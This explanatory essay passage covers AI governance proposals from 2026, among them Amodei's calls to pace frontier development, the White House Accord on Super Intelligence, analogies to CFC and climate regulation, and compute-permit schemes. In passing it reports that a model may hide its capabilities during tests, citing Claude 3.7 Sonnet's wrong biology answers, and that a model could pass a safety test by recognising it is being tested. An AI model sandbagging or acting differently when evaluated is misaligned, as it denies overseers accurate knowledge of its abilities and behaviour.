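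Customers already pay for everyday reliability, and job candidates may reward safety that customers can't see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Zvi likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, AI researchers can judge a company's safety work better than most customers, so hiring may partly make up for the lack of reward from customers.

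### Can a binding first step come before the solution?

Dugoua's study of CFC patents suggests that governments don't have to wait for a cheap solution, because a modest but binding limit can start the search for one. Josephine Schwab, who works on AI governance, argues in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that people in AI safety have ignored three decades of experience with climate change, a slow-moving global risk. A reader who works on climate agreed with many of the parallels on the Effective Altruism Forum, but said they offered little to act on and mostly showed how hard the problem is.

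Schwab replied by proposing to make some capability tests legally binding before deployment, penalize leaving an international agreement, and campaign for AI rules through existing political channels.

Capability tests seem the most promising first step, because a test can prove that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack but not that it will always behave well. However, a model may hide what it can do, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's wrong answers in biology suggest. Schwab also concedes that the thresholds are hard to set because AI changes so fast.

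She bases her second proposal on the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and says the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty. Weak pledges probably did more harm to Paris, since the United States is the only country that has left. Penalties also require someone to detect the violation, and an internal AI model is harder to detect than a shipment of refrigerators.

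*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, enforced by random audits and rising penalties. If evading the rules saves a company $100 million and auditors catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter this. The plan would also reward companies for safety work, which is much harder to measure than sulphur from a chimney.

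### What AI leaders asked for in 2026

Anthropic has long tried to make safety something companies compete on. But in September 2026 Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety could keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. He said some of this coordination would need government help because of legal obstacles.

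Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but did not endorse a particular policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. All of them kept investing in more capable systems, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it, so these statements are weaker evidence than a costly decision would be.

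President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

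On 30 November Amodei called for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he opposes relying on self-regulation because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

Anthropic will itself wait 14 days, as an experiment. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. These delays are better evidence of concern than an essay, because Anthropic loses time while its competitors can continue. A company that waits alone stands to lose more the longer it waits, which may be why Amodei offers two weeks voluntarily and wants a law to require everyone to wait two or three months.

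In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls 14 days absurdly short. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days. Others object to replacing a ban with pacing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. So he still expects a largely technical solution, but doubts it will arrive in time without a slowdown.

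One of Amodei's proposals for legislation closely resembles the limits on CFCs. A government agency would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Developers would then need better alignment methods to sell more capable models, just as chemical companies needed substitutes to stay in the refrigerant business. Amodei hasn't said where the thresholds should be, and the agency would need a safety test that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that it was being tested.
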